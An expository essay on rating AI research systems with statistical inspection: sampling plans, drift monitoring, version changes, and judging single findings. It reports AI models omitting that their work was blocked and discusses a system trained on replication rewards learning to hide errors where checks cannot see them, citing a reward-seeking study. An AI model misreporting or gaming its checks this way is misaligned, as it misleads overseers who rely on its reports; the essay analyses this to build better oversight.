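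If a system has a constant defect rate p, the long-run share of findings that the laboratory replicates is:

Share replicated = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

Suppose the laboratory sets i at 20 and f at one in ten. For the last column, suppose also that the laboratory replaces every false finding it catches with a sound one.

| Defect rate before inspection | Replications per 400 findings | Defect rate after inspection |
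|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 1.7% |
| 5% | 95 | 3.8% |
| 10% | 191 | 5.2% |
| 15% | 297 | 3.9% |

The plan reacts quickly. If the rate of false findings jumps to 15 percent while the laboratory is checking one finding in ten, the laboratory catches the first false one after about 67 findings, of which it has replicated about seven. On average, nine false findings pass unchecked before then. This average is (1 − f)/f, where f is the fraction of findings checked, so it doesn't depend on the new rate.

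According to Hryniewicz, the plan's weakest point is that a single defect triggers full checking. At a defect rate of 5 percent, this would happen once every 20 sampled findings on average. Dodge and a colleague later proposed a version that waits for a second defect before returning to full checking. It gave too little protection against sudden deterioration, so they added a check of the next four items after the first defect.

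Full checking is also the hardest option for a laboratory to sustain. *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (Mikami, 1956) presents a plan designed to avoid full checking, so that it could also be used with destructive tests. The inspector draws a sample from each run of items, moves to a smaller sample after enough samples without defects, and moves back one level after a sample with a defect. However, the plan accepts only samples without defects, and at a 5 percent defect rate a sample of ten has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one, so the plan would need a higher acceptance number for research.

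Another weakness of Dodge's plan is that its guarantee assumes a stable process. In the example, the average defect rate after inspection never exceeds about 5.2 percent if p is constant. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) worked out limits without that assumption, and for this plan the limit is 30 percent. In the worst case, the producer knows which step the inspector is on. Later writers called such a producer an "evil demon". It makes 20 sound items to end the full check, then makes only defective ones until the inspector catches one. That takes ten items on average, so nine defects get through for every 30 items produced.

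Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes a plan by Wald and Wolfowitz that holds up even against such a producer. The inspector divides a batch into N groups of k items and checks one random item from each group in turn. After finding m defects, the inspector checks all the remaining groups completely. The average defect rate after inspection cannot exceed:

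(k − 1)/k × m/N

With 40 groups of ten findings and m set at two, the limit is 4.5 percent. A system with 5 percent defects requires about 135 replications per batch, and one with 15 percent requires about 280. Girshick adds that the producer can still concentrate its defects in certain stretches, so someone who uses only those findings gets a defect rate much higher than 4.5 percent.

### How quickly a laboratory notices a change

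A laboratory that cannot check every finding can still treat each rejected batch as a warning that the defect rate may have risen. The average wait for a warning, in batches, is one divided by the probability of rejection. With 60 replications and an acceptance number of five, a jump from 5 to 15 percent defects triggers a warning in the first batch about 90 percent of the time. A rise to 8 percent takes about three batches on average to trigger one, but a system that stays at 5 percent also produces a false warning about once in 13 batches.

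Control charts allow a different balance between speed and false alarms. The basic chart plots the number of failures in each sample and raises an alarm when that number is more than three standard deviations above its average. For samples of 60 findings at a 5 percent defect rate, the average is three failures and the standard deviation is 1.7, so the alarm goes off at nine or more failures.

This ignores a run of slightly bad samples. A cumulative sum chart adds them up. For example, the laboratory can subtract four from the number of failures in each batch, add the result to a running total that never goes below zero, and raise an alarm when the total reaches five:

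New total = max(0, old total + failures − 4)

Three batches with five, six and six failures give totals of 1, 3 and 5, which triggers the alarm even though no single batch had close to nine failures. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends this type of chart for small shifts and gradual drift.

| Rule, with 60 replications per batch | False alarms at a steady 5% | Average batches to notice 8% | Average batches to notice 15% |
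|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more failures (the acceptance plan) | 1 in 13 batches | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Eight or more failures | 1 in 102 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Nine or more failures (basic control chart) | 1 in 351 | 21 | 1.8 |
| Cumulative sum | 1 in 83 | 5.8 | 1.5 |

The basic chart raises false alarms at close to the rate of 1 in 370 that SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives for ordinary measurements. Any rule catches a jump to 15 percent within about two batches. The choice of rule matters for small rises, which the cumulative sum catches in about six batches and a chart with a similar number of false alarms catches in nearly ten.

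These figures assume perfect replication. If replication has false alarm and miss rates of 10 percent, a rise in defects from 5 to 15 percent raises the failure rate only from 14 to 22 percent. The laboratory would have to set its alarm levels around 14 percent, and it would take longer to notice any change.

### Looking at the results after every replication

Testing by betting is one of the newer methods that allow a laboratory to look at its results at any time, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys it. The laboratory starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the defect rate is still 5 percent. If it bets as though the rate were now 15 percent, its money changes by the same factors as the ratio in Wald's sequential test, 3 for each false finding and about 0.89 for each sound one. If the rate really is 5 percent, the bet is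 fair:

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (0.85 / 0.95) = 1

With a fair bet, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the laboratory plays and however often it checks the balance. A balance of $20 is therefore good evidence that the rate has risen. If the rate has risen to 15 percent, reaching $20 takes an average of about 43 replications by Wald's approximation.

The bet must suit the size of the change. A bet designed for a 15 percent defect rate loses money on average if the true rate is 8 percent. The laboratory can split its dollar among bets for 8, 10 and 15 percent, since a mixture of fair bets is also fair. But small changes are still hard to detect, however often the laboratory checks. Even a bet designed only for 8 percent takes about 370 replications to reach $20, or six months at 60 a month.

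The timing of the change also matters. A dollar that the laboratory started betting in January may have shrunk to almost nothing by June, and it then takes a long time to recover after a change. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by combining bets that start at different times, so that some have always started recently. If the alarm goes off at a total of 1,000, a steady system will run for at least 1,000 replications on average before a false alarm. Confidence sequences offer a related guarantee for estimates. They are intervals that the laboratory can update after every replication, with, for example, a 95 percent chance that the true rate stays inside them throughout. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* describes how to use them when nobody knows the original defect rate.

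According to *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), people already use these methods to monitor the accuracy and fairness of prediction models. The clearest test on AI evaluation is in *Who Drifted* (2026), which tries to determine whether a change in scores comes from the AI system or from the AI judge that scores it. On two datasets, a common method that repeatedly tests the latest results raised false alarms in 75 and 67 percent of the runs where nothing had changed. A betting method raised them in 3 percent, and on one dataset it detected each of three artificial changes in the judge 97 percent of the time. A cumulative method of the older kind also controlled false alarms after calibration, but it missed a subtle change that made the judge more lenient.

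Replication has the same ambiguity. If the failure rate rises, the system may have got worse, or a new team may be running the replications less carefully. A laboratory can tell these apart by regularly replicating a few findings whose status it already knows well. If those start failing as well, the way the team runs replications has probably changed.

### Results that arrive after the model has gone

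The delays above are measured in batches or replications, so their length in months depends on how long replication takes. Suppose a system reports 400 findings a month, and all the replications for a batch run in parallel and take three months. If the defect rate jumps from 5 to 15 percent on 1 January, replicating the January batch will probably reveal the jump, but not until the end of April. By then the system has produced 1,600 findings, about 240 of them false rather than the 80 expected at the old rate. A rise to 8 percent takes almost six months to detect on average. If the developer replaces the model twice a year, that warning arrives at about the same time as the replacement.

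The late rating is still useful for judging the findings, which remain in databases and papers after the model has been replaced. A journal can attach a warning to them, for example. The rating is much less useful for deciding whether to trust the new model.

The beta distribution that Göb and colleagues use for differences between batches can show how much less the old rating counts for a new version. Suppose the old version had a defect rate of 10 percent, and successive versions typically differ by about five percentage points. The old rating then counts for only as much as 35 replications of the new version, even if the laboratory did 720 on the old one. With a typical difference of two points it counts for 224, and with ten points only eight. If six of the first 20 findings from the new version fail, the estimated defect rate is 17 percent when the typical difference is five points.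 Adding the new results to the old ones without this adjustment would give 10.5 percent and hide the apparent increase in defects.

A laboratory could avoid most of the gap by rating a version before using it. The developer would freeze the model, have it produce a batch of findings, and wait for the replications before anyone relies on its work. This seems reasonable for machine-learning results, which might take hours to replicate, but drug trials take so long that the model would be obsolete before its release.

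### Error rates belong to a version

The spread between versions matters more because a new model can be better than the last in some ways and worse in others. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they were more likely to leave out that something had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A research system that does this could analyse half of a dataset and report the result as if it had analysed all of it.

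Models also differ a lot in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured this on questions the models failed to answer correctly, and published the results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of these questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 11 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 4 percent. The models did not all run at the same effort setting, and guessing on factual questions is not the same as reporting false research findings. Still, it would be a mistake to carry a rating over from one model to another, even within the same company.

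An AI system can change while its name stays the same, so a laboratory that records only the name will have no record of the change. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent. Developers don't intend all of these changes. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained how faults in its servers had made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

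### Which changes should void a rating

A strict rule would void the rating after every change, but some AI systems change weekly and would never have a rating. A more workable rule depends on what changed:

| Change | What happens to the rating |
|---|---|
| New model, or further training of the old one | It lapses, and serves only as weak evidence about the new version |
| New prompts, tools or data sources | It lapses until a comparison shows little difference |
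| Different mix of topics | It stays valid for each topic, and the laboratory recalculates the average |
| Unannounced change by the provider | It stays in force until monitoring raises an alarm |
| New replication team or method | It stays valid, but new failure counts are not comparable with old ones |

It is reasonable to treat prompts almost as seriously as models, because a few lines of text can change an error rate a good deal. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions in GPT-6.2.

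A change in topics alone can also set off an alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* notes a similar problem with loan models, where a different mix of cases can change some measures of performance. The laboratory should therefore compare failures within each topic before it attributes the alarm to the system.

Showing that a small update made no difference takes many replications. To distinguish a 5 percent defect rate from 8 percent, with a 10 percent risk of each kind of error, a laboratory would need about 890 replications of each version. Even distinguishing 5 percent from 15 percent takes about 120 of each. The laboratory can avoid many of these replications by giving both versions the same research questions. If the versions report the same finding on 360 of 400 questions, each of those findings is true for both or false for both, so it cannot contribute to a difference in defect rates.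 The laboratory only has to replicate the findings on the 40 questions where the versions disagree. This works only while the old version is still available, which is a good reason to ask developers to keep it for a few months after an update.

### When the system learns from inspection

Inspecting telephone parts didn't change the parts, although the factory might change in response. An AI system can learn directly from the results if the developer rewards it for findings that replicate and penalises it for those that don't. This may well improve the system, but it also trains the system to produce findings that pass the replication, and some of those are false.

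Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied a related tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward. The experiment did not involve research findings, but it suggests that this kind of training can shift a model towards whatever its grader rewards. A system rewarded when its findings replicate could therefore learn to produce findings with flaws that replication does not detect.

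Suppose replication catches 90 percent of ordinary errors but none of a second kind, such as those caused by a confounding factor that the original study and the replication share. The next table leaves out false alarms to keep the numbers simple.

| | Ordinary errors | Errors replication cannot see | True defect rate | Replications that fail | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 2% | 10% | 7.2% | 28% |
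| After training, hidden errors unchanged | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0.9% | 70% |
| After training, hidden errors increase | 1% | 9% | 10% | 0.9% | 91% |

In both cases, the laboratory sees the failure rate fall from 7.2 to 0.9 percent after training. In one case the system has become much better, and in the other it makes as many errors as before but in places that nobody checks. If the laboratory corrects its result with the old miss rate, it will estimate a defect rate of about 1.3 percent in both cases. This estimate is too low even when the training has worked well, because the remaining errors are mostly ones that replication misses.

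Drawing the sample at random does not prevent this. It keeps the system from predicting which findings the inspector will check, which rules out the demon's trick of behaving well only during full inspection, but the system can still learn how the inspector checks them. For the same reason, keeping half of the sampled findings out of training does not help much if the laboratory replicates both halves in the same way.

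The laboratory needs a second checking method whose results never reach the developer in enough detail to train on. If the training uses replications in other hospitals' records, for example, the rating could be based on a small number of randomised trials, which do not share the same confounding factors. The two methods should agree about as well after training as before. If the failure rate keeps falling in the records but not in the trials, the miss rate has probably gone up.

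Withholding the trial results deprives the developer of the results that would be most useful to learn from. A compromise is to release them when the version is retired and choose a different method for the next one. Some information still leaks through published ratings, since developers will change their systems if a rating is bad. But this is much slower than training on every result, and developers can learn little from a single percentage about how to fool the test.

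## What a system's rating says about a single finding

Suppose a laboratory has an up-to-date rating for an AI system that puts its defect rate at 10 percent. The system reports that patients relapse less often on drug A than on drug B, and a doctor wants to act on this finding, which nobody has replicated. If all she knows about the finding is which system produced it, she should give it a 90 percent chance of being true.

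She usually also knows how plausible the claim was beforehand, how large the effect is, and what confidence the system reported.

### From a base rate to one claim

The 90 percent is only a starting probability. Bayes' rule adjusts it for evidence about the particular finding:

Odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the finding is true / probability if it is false)

A finding with a 90 percent probability of being true has odds of 9 to 1. Suppose the system marks some findings "high confidence", and in past samples it gave that label to 60 percent of the true findings and 20 percent of the false ones. The label multiplies the odds by 3, raising them to 27 to 1, or 96 percent. Without the label, the probability drops to 82 percent.

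If a system calls every finding "high confidence", that label doesn't help distinguish true findings from false ones, however accurate the system is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore recommends reporting correctness separately from calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual success. Measuring calibration takes many replications, because a sample of 60 findings at a 10 percent defect rate contains only about six false ones. The doctor also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If the system reports only statistically significant results, its rating already reflects that filter, so significance alone is no reason to put a finding's chance of being true above 90 percent.

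Prior plausibility can matter more than anything else. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the share of positive findings that are true:

Share true = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

R is the number of true relationships for every false one among those the researchers test, 1 − β is the power of the study, and α is the chance that a test of a false relationship comes out positive. With a power of 80 percent and α at 5 percent, the formula gives these results:

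| Tested hypotheses that are true | Positive findings that are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |

Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect schizophrenia risk. With 60 percent power, a variant that barely passes the usual 5 percent threshold has only about a 0.12 percent chance of being one that affects risk. A similar problem arises when an AI system screens thousands of possible relationships without correcting for the number of tests.

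Forecasting competitions give some idea of how far evidence about one claim can move its probability. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a contest in which teams built automated methods to score, from 0 to 1, how likely social science and health claims were to replicate. In the first round, the claims with the highest scores replicated hardly more often than those with the lowest. In the second, 78 percent of claims in the top fifth by score replicated, compared with 33 percent in the bottom fifth. In the third, which had only 41 claims, the figures were 61 and 29 percent.

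People can also judge which claims are more likely to replicate. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, two groups of forecasters each had an AUC of 0.76. This means that, given one claim that replicated and one that did not, they scored the replicated claim higher about 76 percent of the time. The test used only 37 replications, and none of the claims came from an AI system, but it seems clear that a reader can often judge a single finding better than by relying on the average rate.

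### The reference class problem

The starting probability is itself less certain than it looks, because every finding belongs to many classes. Suppose the laboratory's records contain these results:

| Class that includes the drug A finding | Replications attempted | Replications that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings from the system | 720 | 72 | 10% |
| Findings about drugs | 60 | 15 | 25% |
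| Findings based on over 10,000 patients | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Findings about drugs, based on over 10,000 patients | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Even if replication never makes a mistake, the doctor could justify starting from 90, 75 or 96 percent. The narrowest class fits best, but its three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 71 percent. If she keeps narrowing the class, it will eventually contain only the drug A finding, which nobody has replicated.

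Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and often treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations face versions of it, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. The doctor therefore still faces the problem if she calls her number a personal judgement.

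A statistical model can combine the classes. If the topic and the number of patients affect the odds of failure independently, the table implies a failure rate of about 11 percent for large drug studies. But only three replications directly test that assumption.

Real data has the same ambiguity. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 55 percent of its 274 claims replicated, or 49 percent when each paper counts once. Someone reading one claim could reasonably start from either number. Someone reading a synthesis from Kosmos could likewise start from 79 percent, the figure for all statements, or 58 percent, the figure for syntheses.

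The problem is easier for a laboratory with many findings. If one class gives a 25 percent failure rate for large drug studies and another gives 4 percent, the laboratory can replicate 30 more large drug studies and learn which figure is further off. This improves the estimate for the class but still doesn't distinguish the drug A finding from the others in it. The laboratory should also choose its classes before it sees the results, because otherwise a developer can always find a class with a flattering rate.

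### Routine and striking findings

The choice of class matters most when people use some findings far more than others. Suppose a system reports 1,000 findings, 900 routine and 100 striking, and the striking ones account for 80 percent of later use.

| | Routine | Striking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| False findings | 45 (5%) | 40 (40%) | 85 (8.5%) |
| Share of later use | 20% | 80% | 100% |
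| Share of all use that rests on false findings | 1% | 32% | 33% |

The plan with 60 replications and an acceptance number of five accepts this batch about 60 percent of the time. The 8.5 percent rating is correct, but a third of the work that builds on the batch rests on false findings. Stratifying by topic would not help if the striking findings were spread across all topics.

The system could produce these defect rates even if it tested striking claims as rigorously as routine ones. With 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance threshold for both, Ioannidis's formula gives these rates if about 54 percent of the routine hypotheses and about 9 percent of the striking ones are true.

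Nobody has measured how people divide their attention among AI findings. For human research, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that papers that fail to replicate attract more citations, 16 more a year according to Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations*. Their tentative explanation, reported in UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*, is that journal reviewers apply lower standards of reproducibility to more interesting results. The Big Think article also mentions a 2020 analysis that found the two kinds of paper circulate equally fast. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether weak findings get more attention, and people can cite a paper without relying on it, but neither analysis found that readers favour reliable findings.

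### The winner's curse

Striking findings are more often wrong partly because they are less plausible, and partly because of how people select them. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* (Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli, 2008) compares this selection to an auction for oil-drilling rights. Each firm estimates how much oil is in the ground, and the average estimate is about right. But the firm with the highest estimate bids the most, so the winner has usually overestimated and may lose money. Journals do something similar when they choose the largest effects and most exciting stories from many studies. Among the 49 most-cited papers on medical treatments from 1990 to 2004, a quarter of the randomised trials and five of the six non-randomised studies had been contradicted or found to be exaggerated by 2005.

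The size of the exaggeration depends on how noisy the experiments are. If true effects and measurement errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, then:

Expected true effect = observed effect × s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose an AI system compares hundreds of training methods whose true improvements have a standard deviation of one point, and the best appears to be four points better than the standard method.

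| Standard deviation of the error | Expected true improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 1 point | 2 points |
| 2 points | 0.8 points |

If all the experiments are equally precise, a larger result is still better evidence that the method helps at all. The winner's curse mainly exaggerates the claimed size of the effect, so it produces the most defects when the claim includes a size. Noise makes this worse, because the most extreme results tend to come from the least precise experiments.

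*An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* measured winner's curse in UK Biobank, a large British health database. The researchers split the data into three parts 100 times and looked for gene variants associated with body mass index. When a variant passed the significance threshold, its association was up to five times as strong as its average across all 100 splits. For variants with very strong evidence, the inflation was below 25 percent. A reader should therefore look at an effect's precision as well as its size.

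Some evidence suggests a similar tradeoff in AI-generated research. *StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) had five systems explore 40 datasets without a set question. An AI judge scored each claim from 1 to 5 for how well the analysis supported it, and again for how much value it added to a basic first analysis. The system that scored highest for support (4.78 on average) scored lowest for added value (1.44). When the researchers made a plain agent track patterns and test competing hypotheses, its added value rose from 2.47 to 3.23, but its support fell from 4.22 to 3.18. These scores are the AI judge's opinions of the evidence, and nobody replicated the claims.

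*Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* points out that a scientist who knows enough about how results were selected can correct for the selection. This may be easier with AI systems than with human researchers, because a system can log everything it tried. A reader who sees from the log that the four-point improvement was the best of 300 results can shrink their estimate of it accordingly.

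### Sampling in proportion to use

Auditors can use monetary unit sampling when a few items matter much more than the rest. An auditor checking a company's invoices cares more about how much money is misstated than about how many invoices are wrong. *Learning Sampling in Financial Statement Audits using Vector Quantised Autoencoder Neural Networks* (2020) explains that this method treats each unit of money as a sampling unit. The auditor in effect draws dollars at random and checks the invoices they belong to, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be drawn as a $100 one.

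A laboratory can treat expected use in the same way. Let wᵢ be the expected use of finding i, for example a forecast of its citations, and W the total for all N findings. The laboratory makes n draws, picks finding i with probability wᵢ / W each time, and allows repeats. The estimate is then simple:

Share of use that rests on false findings = failed draws / n

The same sample also gives the ordinary defect rate, if each failed draw counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

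Defect rate = (1/n) × sum over failed draws of W / (N × wᵢ)

In the example with 1,000 findings, about 48 of 60 draws are striking findings. Some findings come up more than once, so the laboratory runs about 50 replications. About 20 of the 60 draws fail, giving the correct estimate that a third of use rests on false findings, with a margin of about 12 percentage points. A simple random sample of 60 would contain only six striking findings, and the margin for this estimate would be about 31 points. However, the 60 draws give a worse estimate of the ordinary defect rate, with a margin of 11 points instead of 7, because each false routine finding in the sample counts 36 times as much as a false striking one.

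The weakness of this method is that a finding's use has to be forecast, whereas an invoice's amount is printed on it. Young and colleagues note that people usually can't tell which scientific information will turn out to be most useful. If the laboratory expects striking findings to get half of all use, it will estimate that 22.5 percent of use rests on false findings, when the real figure is 33 percent. A finding with a forecast of zero can't be selected, so no later correction can account for it if it becomes popular. The forecast can also change how much findings are used, because it influences which ones are checked, and people may avoid those that fail and favor those that pass.

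One remedy is to make half the draws in proportion to expected use and half with equal chances. Every finding then has some chance of selection, and the laboratory can reweight the results when it learns the real use. Another remedy is to draw a simple random sample and apply the weights later. *Sample Design for Medicaid and Healthcare Audits* (2018) describes how auditors do this with a ratio estimator. They find the improper share of the money in a random sample of claims and multiply it by the total amount claimed. This method needs no forecast of use, but for research it has the 31-point margin.

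### A perfect rating against one replication

Suppose the drug A finding is one of the striking ones, with a 60 percent chance of being true. The laboratory could replicate it directly, in a study with 90 percent power and a miss rate of 5 percent. If it passes, the probability becomes:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 96%

The laboratory could instead replicate thousands of other striking findings, until it knew that exactly 60 percent of them were true. The drug A finding would still have a 60 percent chance of being true. A more precise estimate of the rate helps people who use many findings, but the chance that a single finding is true depends only on the best estimate, which may not change as precision improves.

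Kosmos linked two genes, CDO1 and OGT, to the radiation response of breast cancer cells. Nusrat and Nusrat reported that direct tests supported the link for CDO1 but not for OGT. No one could have used a rating of Kosmos to predict which link would be supported, because the same rating would apply to both.

The rating is still useful for interpreting the replication:

| | Before replication | If it passes | If it fails |
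|---|---|---|---|
| Routine finding | 95% | 99.7% | 67% |
| Striking finding | 60% | 96% | 14% |

A routine finding that fails one replication is still more likely true than false, because more true routine findings fail than false ones. A laboratory that discarded it would usually be making a mistake.

All of this depends on the miss rate, the share of false findings that pass replication. If the replication shares a confounding factor with the original study and half of all false findings pass, a successful replication raises the probability that the striking finding is true to only 73 percent.

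### Conclusions that need ten findings

Scientists often combine findings, and small error rates add up. If a conclusion depends on ten findings, and each is independently 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. For that chance to be 95 percent, each finding would have to be about 99.5 percent likely to be true.

The chance that all ten findings are true also depends on how their errors are related. It is 95 percent if the findings are either all true or all false, but only 50 percent if no two errors ever occur together. If a conclusion needs only eight of the ten to be true, no matter which, and the findings are independent, the chance that enough of them are true is almost 99 percent.

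According to Mitchener and colleagues, a typical Kosmos discovery contains 25 claims. If each claim had an independent 79.4 percent chance of being accurate, all 25 would be accurate about 0.3 percent of the time. If the claims instead fell into eight or nine independent groups, with the claims in each group either all accurate or all inaccurate, the figure would be 13 to 16 percent. Neither figure estimates how often Kosmos's discoveries are true, since many would still be true with a few details wrong. But a reader who sees "79.4 percent accurate" could easily expect a whole discovery to be that reliable.

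Replicating all ten findings is expensive and often gives mixed results. Even if all ten are true and each replication has 90 percent power, at least one replication will fail about 65 percent of the time. Testing the conclusion itself is often better. If the conclusion starts with a 60 percent chance of being true, one successful replication raises that to 96 percent, as with the striking finding.

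### Whether a good record is enough

People often trust a result because of its source's record. A nurse trusts a calibrated thermometer without checking each reading against another one. Hospitals trust blood tests from accredited laboratories, and courts give weight to a witness's record of honesty. Formal standards also allow this. The definition of conformity assessment that Göb and colleagues quote covers a "product, process, system, person or body", so an inspector can assess a source instead of each thing it produces.

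Direct replication also relies on a record. The 90 percent power and 5 percent miss rate in the example describe how well a replication method works in general, and nobody checks whether it worked in a particular case. Anyone who refuses to rely on a source's record would also have to refuse to rely on replications.

A thermometer measures the same quantity in the same way each time, and its maker knows roughly how large its errors are. An AI research system may work on a different question every hour, which makes it more like a witness. Its findings, like the reports of even an honest witness, deserve less confidence when they are extraordinary.

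The stronger objection concerns rare errors that do great harm. Suppose a batch of 1,000 findings contains 84 ordinary false ones that each cause $10,000 of harm, and one false claim about a safe dose that causes $10 million. That claim causes 92 percent of the total harm but raises the defect rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. A random sample of 60 findings would miss it 94 percent of the time. Over a long series of such batches, the laboratory would need about 3,000 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such error.

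Sampling in proportion to possible harm would make the dangerous claim more likely to be selected. But this works only if someone recognises beforehand how much damage the claim could do, and in that case it makes more sense to replicate the claim than to leave its selection to chance. Deming's cost rule, applied to this one finding, also favours replicating it.

A system's good record therefore seems an acceptable substitute for replication when a mistake has minor consequences, someone will notice it, and the user relies on many findings whose errors average out. These conditions hold for a scientist who uses a system's routine findings to choose her next experiments, but not for a hospital that changes a dose because of one finding.

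### A probability in place of a verdict

All these users get the same accept or reject verdict. The batch with 85 false findings fails about 40 percent of the time, and the laboratory then withholds 915 true findings along with the false ones. Göb and colleagues want inspectors to report the probability that a batch meets its quality limit. The laboratory could do the same for individual findings by publishing the whole batch and giving each routine finding a 95 percent probability of being true and each striking one 60 percent. Readers could then set their own thresholds, and a doctor who needs more than 60 percent would know which finding to have replicated.

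SCORE, the programme that tested social science claims, set out to score a large number of claims for how likely each was to replicate (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*). Its human forecasts did fairly well, unlike its automated ones. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) adds that different measures of a claim's credibility were only weakly related, so a laboratory can't simply use an easy check, such as reproduction, as a proxy for replication.

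Published probabilities can also reflect the base rate of a different class of claims. In the forecasting competition, 52 percent of claims replicated in the first round, 55 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third. In the third round, the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have anchored on the earlier results. The third round also had few claims, and they came from a different project, on health behaviour.

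A laboratory can test its own probabilities against its random sample. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and always stating 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

| Probabilities the laboratory publishes | Brier score, each finding counted equally | Brier score, weighted by use |
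|---|---|---|
| 91.5% for every finding | 0.078 | 0.28 |
| 95% for routine, 60% for striking | 0.067 | 0.20 |

If all findings count equally, giving each its own probability looks slightly better than giving them all the batch average. If findings are weighted by use, the batch average does worse than giving every finding 50 percent, even though it is exactly right for the batch as a whole.

Some users, such as database curators, will still need a yes or no on each finding. With a threshold of 90 percent, they would include the 900 routine findings and hold back the striking ones until someone replicates them. The database would then be missing 60 true findings, compared with 915 if the laboratory had rejected the batch.
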